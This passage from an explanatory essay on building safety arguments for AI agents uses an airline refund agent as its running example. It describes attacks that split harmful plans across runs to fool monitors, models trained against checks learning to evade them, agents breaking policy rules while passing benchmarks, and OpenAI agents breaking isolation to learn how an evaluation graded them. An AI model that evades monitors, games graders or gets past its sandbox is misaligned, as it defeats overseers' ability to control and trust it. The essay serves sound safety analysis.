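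1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Independence is again a strong assumption, but Wu and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need it. An attacker can split a harmful plan into pieces that are each acceptable alone and spread them over many runs. Suppose the airline's agent may give an unhappy customer a €50 voucher without asking the staff. A dishonest customer could start a new conversation every day with a new complaint and collect €1,500 in a month. If each conversation is indistinguishable from an honest one, no judge, however capable, can identify the dishonest ones from the conversations alone.

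Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data a monitor receives across all the runs, including any notes the agent recalls, is statistically the same during an attack as during honest work, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The monitor can do better only with evidence from outside that data. For the vouchers, the airline's database could keep a running total for each customer, and the gate could check it. This would work only if the customer could not open new accounts.

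A risk score that fades over time is not enough, because an attacker who knows how quickly it fades can wait until it is low and then continue. The wait required does not get longer as the agent's job goes on. LoopHarness, the researchers' own system, stops the score from fading once the agent or an outsider breaks one of a fixed set of rules, for example by resubmitting rejected work without new permission.

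In tests, attacks on the information that agents carry between runs succeeded between 88.4% and 97.6% of the time against the other defences, and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness. The researchers built these attacks to exploit the gap that LoopHarness closes, so an operator should expect a smaller difference from attacks in general. The results still show that a low attack success rate on single tasks cannot support a claim about an agent that runs for months.

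### Training against a check

Developers can make a model's proposals much safer by training it on a check's results. In a test from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an untrained model completed tasks safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only task success reduced this rate to 25.0%, whereas training that also penalised violations detected by programmed checks raised it to 91.7%.

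Such training can nevertheless make the check's measured miss rate worthless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 proposals are harmful, and the check catches 98 of them. The developers then penalise the model whenever the check refuses a proposal, until the model replaces those 98 proposals with harmless ones. The model still makes the two harmful proposals that the check misses, so the check's miss rate has risen from 2% to 100%, although its code has not changed.

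The amount of harm is the same as before, but the safety argument is now wrong. If the airline multiplied the new rate of harmful proposals (2 in 10,000) by the old miss rate (2%), it would claim that 4 in a million proposals do harm, when the true figure is 50 times higher.

The harm can also grow if breaking a rule helps the model earn its reward, because training then favours violations that the check misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models trained against real monitors learned to evade them. The results were worse than with simulated monitors that were less accurate but made unrelated errors, which have no pattern for a model to learn.

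Updating the check during training can help. Coding models can pass tests by using shortcuts instead of solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that penalises known shortcuts, which developers update with new ones as training goes on. On average over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a known shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But these figures come from the same monitor, so passes that used a shortcut it could not detect were counted as legitimate.

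Choosing between models has a similar effect to training them. If the airline tries ten versions of its agent and keeps the one with the fewest refusals, it may have picked the version whose violations the gate misses most often. The airline should therefore keep at least one check out of both training and selection, and measure that check's miss rate on the final model.

A programmed gate that fully decides whether a requirement is met is much less exposed to this problem. If the gate blocks every refund above the amount paid, there are no missed overpayments for training to reward, so the safety argument can still rely on the gate for that requirement. Training can still push the model towards harms that the gate does not check for, such as persuading a customer to give up a refund that the policy allows.

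## Writing the safety argument part by part

The airline's evidence about its refund agent may now include a proof about the gate, test runs of the whole agent and a measured miss rate for a judge. In a safety argument, the airline has to state which harm each piece of evidence covers and how strongly.

Huang proposes an assurance ledger for this. Each entry covers one requirement for one deployment, meaning a particular combination of model, prompt, policy, tools, permissions and environment. The airline writes down the requirement and the situations where it applies, then decides what evidence would be enough. It chooses a method that can determine whether the requirement is met and compares the result with the evidence it decided it needed.

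The result is one of four types of claim:

- **Exact:** the requirement holds in every run of this deployment, provided that stated assumptions are true. A gate can support this.
- **Test suite:** the situation came up at least a set number of times in a named set of runs, and the agent never broke the requirement.
- **Risk bound:** the chance of a violation is below some figure, with a stated confidence, for a stated mix of requests.
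- **Descriptive:** a measurement that supports none of the above, such as how many past failures a monitor would have caught.

The airline marks a requirement as established if there is enough evidence that it is met. If a method in use could show whether the requirement is met, but the evidence is missing or shows violations, the requirement is addressed but not established. If no method in use could show this, the requirement is unaddressed.

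Huang proves a condition for choosing a method: if two cases look identical to a checker but the requirement holds in only one, the checker must be wrong about one of them. The refund gate therefore needs new information, such as a confirmation, rather than better code, to tell which Lisbon flight the customer meant.

### What 456 telecom runs established

Huang tried the ledger on published τ²-bench records of a phone company's agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and had attempted each of 114 tasks four times. Huang took 20 rules from the company's policy and added checking methods one at a time.

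| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | A broken rule anywhere in the run | 391 |
| Support check | A sale or a claim of success that the agent's own readings do not justify | 401 |
| Learned monitor | Signs that the run will fail the benchmark | 407 |

In one run, the agent broke a rule by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, then handed the customer to a human. The benchmark required only the handover, so it scored the run as a success. The rule checker found this violation in 30 runs, 22 of which had passed the benchmark. In another run, the agent told a customer twice that they had plenty of data left, then sold them more. No rule forbade the sale, but the support check caught it.

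Each method looks for only one kind of failure, so the 49 runs that no method flagged don't show that the agent complied. The agent did not necessarily do harm in the other 407, since many of the broken rules concern procedure, such as checking the phone's status bar before attempting a repair. The learned monitor's threshold also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of runs, so the six runs that only the monitor flagged may have been fine.

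The monitor learned from the benchmark's scores. It detected 161 of the 231 failures that the benchmark found, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Huang therefore counts two sources of evidence as one if they share labels.

A good benchmark score has the same limit. If V is a rule violation and F is a failure on the benchmark, then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F)

Repeating the benchmark gives a better estimate of P(F) but no information about the last term. An airline that knows its agent resolves 99% of cases still has to measure how often the agent breaks a rule while resolving them.

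Huang also replayed the 30 restorations through a gate, which blocked them all. The replay flagged no new runs, but it supports an exact claim for a deployment that includes the gate. The same rule is still not established for the deployment without the gate. The rule refers to the contract date on record. No method uses anything beyond the records, so none addresses whether the agent ever restores a line whose contract has actually ended.

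Seven of the 20 rules met the test-suite standard, but that shows less than it may seem to. The agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message, which applied in all 456 runs. Counting the 114 tasks as independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, but four attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Even the 2.6% applies to real customers only if the tasks resemble their requests.

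### A ledger for the refund agent

A ledger for the airline could start with eight harms.

| Harm | Part credited | Type of claim | Main assumptions | Left to the model or to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund exceeds the amount paid | Gate | Exact | Every payment passes through the gate; the payment record is right | Nothing |
| Refund goes to an attacker's card | Executor, which pays only the original card | Exact | No other route to the payment system | Staff handle expired cards |
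| Same refund is paid twice | Gate's reservation; bank's check of order numbers | Exact for the gate, test suite for the bank | All conversations share one log | Staff resolve payments with an unknown outcome |
| Refund is for someone else's booking | Capabilities issued at login | Exact | The person logged in is the customer | Staff handle stolen accounts and relatives' requests |
| Refund is for a flight already taken | Gate | Exact for the recorded state | The boarding list is complete | Staff correct late records |
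| Refund rests on a false claim of bereavement | Labeller and staff | Risk bound | Test cases include realistic fraud | Judging the message and the document |
| Wrong Lisbon flight is cancelled | Model and the customer's confirmation | Risk bound | Trials resemble real requests; customers read the screen | Choosing the flight |
| Customer is wrongly told that no refund is due | Model | Risk bound | Reviewers of sampled chats know the policy | All advice |

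The entries for overpayments, attackers' cards, double payments, other people's bookings and completed flights need no evidence about the model's behaviour. They still hold if the model is replaced, as long as the gate, tools and permissions stay the same and still cannot be bypassed.

Entries that rely on the model take a lot of testing to support. To be 95% confident that the agent cancels the wrong flight in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, the airline would need 2,995 independent, realistic trials without an error, and it would have to repeat them for each new model.

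No gate can check whether the agent's advice is misleading. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a ticket is not refundable, the customer may give up, and the agent never proposes a call for the gate to check. The airline can reduce this harm by using ordinary code to show on the booking page whether each ticket qualifies for a refund. The model would still answer questions about unusual cases, so people would need to review a sample of its answers.

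Risk bounds for different harms add up, because any one harm makes a conversation unsafe. If wrong cancellations occur in at most 0.1% of conversations and bad advice in at most 1%, each with 95% confidence, then at most 1.1% of conversations contain either, with at least 90% confidence. Huang's rule for combining bounds does not require independent failures. Exact claims add nothing to the total while their assumptions hold. Doubts about those assumptions should be estimated separately, for example with Littlewood and Rushby's probability that a gate is imperfect.

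To turn the filled-in table into an argument, the airline should explain under each entry why its evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for omitting this reasoning when it claims, directly from evidence, that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

### Giving the model no credit

The strictest way to fill in a ledger is to credit only the programmed parts. Nobody can fully inspect a model, attackers can influence it, and operators often replace it. A claim that gives the model no credit avoids all three problems, and the airline loses nothing by making such a claim about overpayments.

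This approach works for the case of the wrong Lisbon flight only if the agent does less. The airline could have customers pick the flight from a list themselves, or have staff approve every cancellation. Limiting what the agent can do does not remove every harm, because even the read-only agents that Sankar and colleagues tested could do harm through what they said.

Giving the model no credit also requires the barriers to hold even if the model tries to get past them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI agents trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They write that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they place their own view between that community's and that of cybersecurity specialists. The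 incident supports both sides of the argument over whether to give the model credit. OpenAI could not have relied on the models' restraint, but the isolation also failed, partly because the models were working against it.

### Requirements that need both parts

*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that some requirements need learned and programmed parts together. Its example is an agent that must not help anyone produce weapons. The agent needs a model to recognise which pieces of information are dangerous in combination, and ordinary software to control what it stores and reveals across many sessions. The model cannot detect a slow accumulation of dangerous information without the software's records, which the software cannot interpret itself. The system can therefore behave unsafely even when each part works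 correctly.

The paper proposes training models to look for and use the information that programmed parts hold, and designing those parts to provide it. This changes how failure rates combine. If either the model or the gate can stop a harm, both have to fail for it to occur. If stopping the harm takes both, one failure is enough:

P(harm) ≤ P(model's part fails) + P(programmed part fails)

The airline would need evidence about both parts and about the exchange between them, including how often the model fails to use a record it should have used. If the airline replaced the model, it would need to run new tests.

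An operator can sometimes avoid a joint requirement by accepting a cruder rule. For example, it can limit the number of €50 vouchers each customer can get without judging whether their complaints are genuine, but it will then also refuse some honest customers. Weapons information has no obvious quantity to cap, so the paper's argument is much stronger there.

### Layers with probabilistic contracts

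*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety claim into three layers, according to when the necessary information becomes available. Each layer's contract is that if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a certain probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed.

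1. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

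A check of the plan alone could not have known about the procedure or the resident. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

With 99% for each layer, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. A more exact version multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(safe) = p_U × p_(O|U) × p_(F|O,U)

where p_(O|U) is the chance that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee did, and the last factor is the chance that the functional guarantee holds given both.

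Another of the paper's bounds is wrong. It takes the simple bound and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs and never otherwise, the system is safe on 90% of runs. The simple bound gives 70%, which is valid, but the other gives 100%, which is too high. Layers that all rely on one language model could well fail together like this, so an operator should not use that bound.

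Bensalem and colleagues argue that fewer than three layers cannot work. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count a single component that makes all three checks at the right times as a hidden three-layer design. The refund agent has no arm to control, so its last layer would be little more than the database transaction and the payment order.

Each check on a refund still needs facts from the moment it runs, but the probabilities are hard to obtain. Each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds do not apply directly. Bensalem and colleagues also accept that a new model requires new estimates from new runs, although the contracts can stay the same.

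### Proving safety against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims for stronger guarantees. Its framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. SOTERIA is a small example, with tool contracts as the world model, policy formulas as the specification, and Dafny as the verifier.

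Proofs are attractive because they cover situations nobody thought to test. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where they are achievable, but think they are the wrong target for a whole agent, because a language model's output varies from run to run and sensor data is incomplete and noisy.

Neither point rules out the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, which can be bounds on a probability. An exact claim about a gate that refuses every forbidden call is also possible, even if the model is random. The world model is the harder problem, because the guarantee holds only if that model is accurate, just as SOTERIA's proofs hold only if the tool contracts are true.

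For refund payments, the world model can consist of a database, a payment service and a handful of tools, all of which the airline can test. Proving that the agent never misleads a customer would require a model of how customers understand what they read, and nobody has one accurate enough for a proof. This approach is therefore promising for payments but offers little for advice.

### Arguing about the whole system

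*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system and the people around it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and autonomy. An integrated one connects technical claims with their social and ethical setting, and a grounded one relies on established safety practice, such as identifying hazards first. Separate arguments about ethics, the wider system and the models support one overall case.

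They give the example of a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. The model cannot cause that harm by itself. Someone must want to use the knowledge and have the resources to do so, and the software around the model affects what that person can obtain. Testing the model alone therefore measures only part of the risk.

This approach corrects a weakness of the ledger, which covers only the requirements somebody has written down. If the airline lists only ways to lose money, a gate that refuses every refund will look perfect. A balanced argument would also include harm to customers who are owed money, which is why the refund agent's ledger includes bad advice.

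But an argument about the whole system does not establish how much credit each part deserves. The airline still has to show that the gate caps refunds, and evidence about the company's safety culture cannot replace a test of the gate. It makes sense to use the whole-system argument to find the harms and the connections between parts, and the ledger to support each claim.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem reasonable. They also mention the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which warned that safety cases can become a paper exercise. The airline should therefore judge its ledger by whether the ledger leads to changes, such as closing an unguarded route to the payment system.

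### Credit for what a model cannot yet do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a part-by-part safety argument from a frontier AI developer. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own, makes separate claims about the models and the safeguards. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm. It also claims that safeguards such as sandboxes, monitoring and classifiers that block actions would probably limit the damage, but with less confidence for misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

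*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

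The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR therefore agreed that the risk was low, but METR relied on a limit in the model's capabilities that no one had designed to last. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes capability-based claims as ones in which designers have deliberately restricted what a system can do. The refund agent's lack of a payment password is a restriction of this kind, and it stays in place until somebody changes it. The limit METR relied on goes away as developers make models more capable, even if every safeguard stays the same.

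It is also becoming harder to tell when the support has gone. To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, evaluators need tasks that it fails:

- Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. Its tests of autonomy had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.
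- In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of other evidence.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

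Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, the safety argument can no longer rely on its lack of capability. Evidence about the model's intentions is not yet strong enough to take its place. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

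A safety argument can rely partly on safeguards, but only if developers keep checking that they work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

The airline may be relying on its model's limits without having written this down. Its exact claims assume that every payment passes through the gate. If that is true only because the current model has not found the old password in a configuration file, a better model could find it and bypass the gate. It would be better to delete the password, but the airline should at least record such an assumption with the model version and the date of the last test, and mark the entry as not established when either changes.
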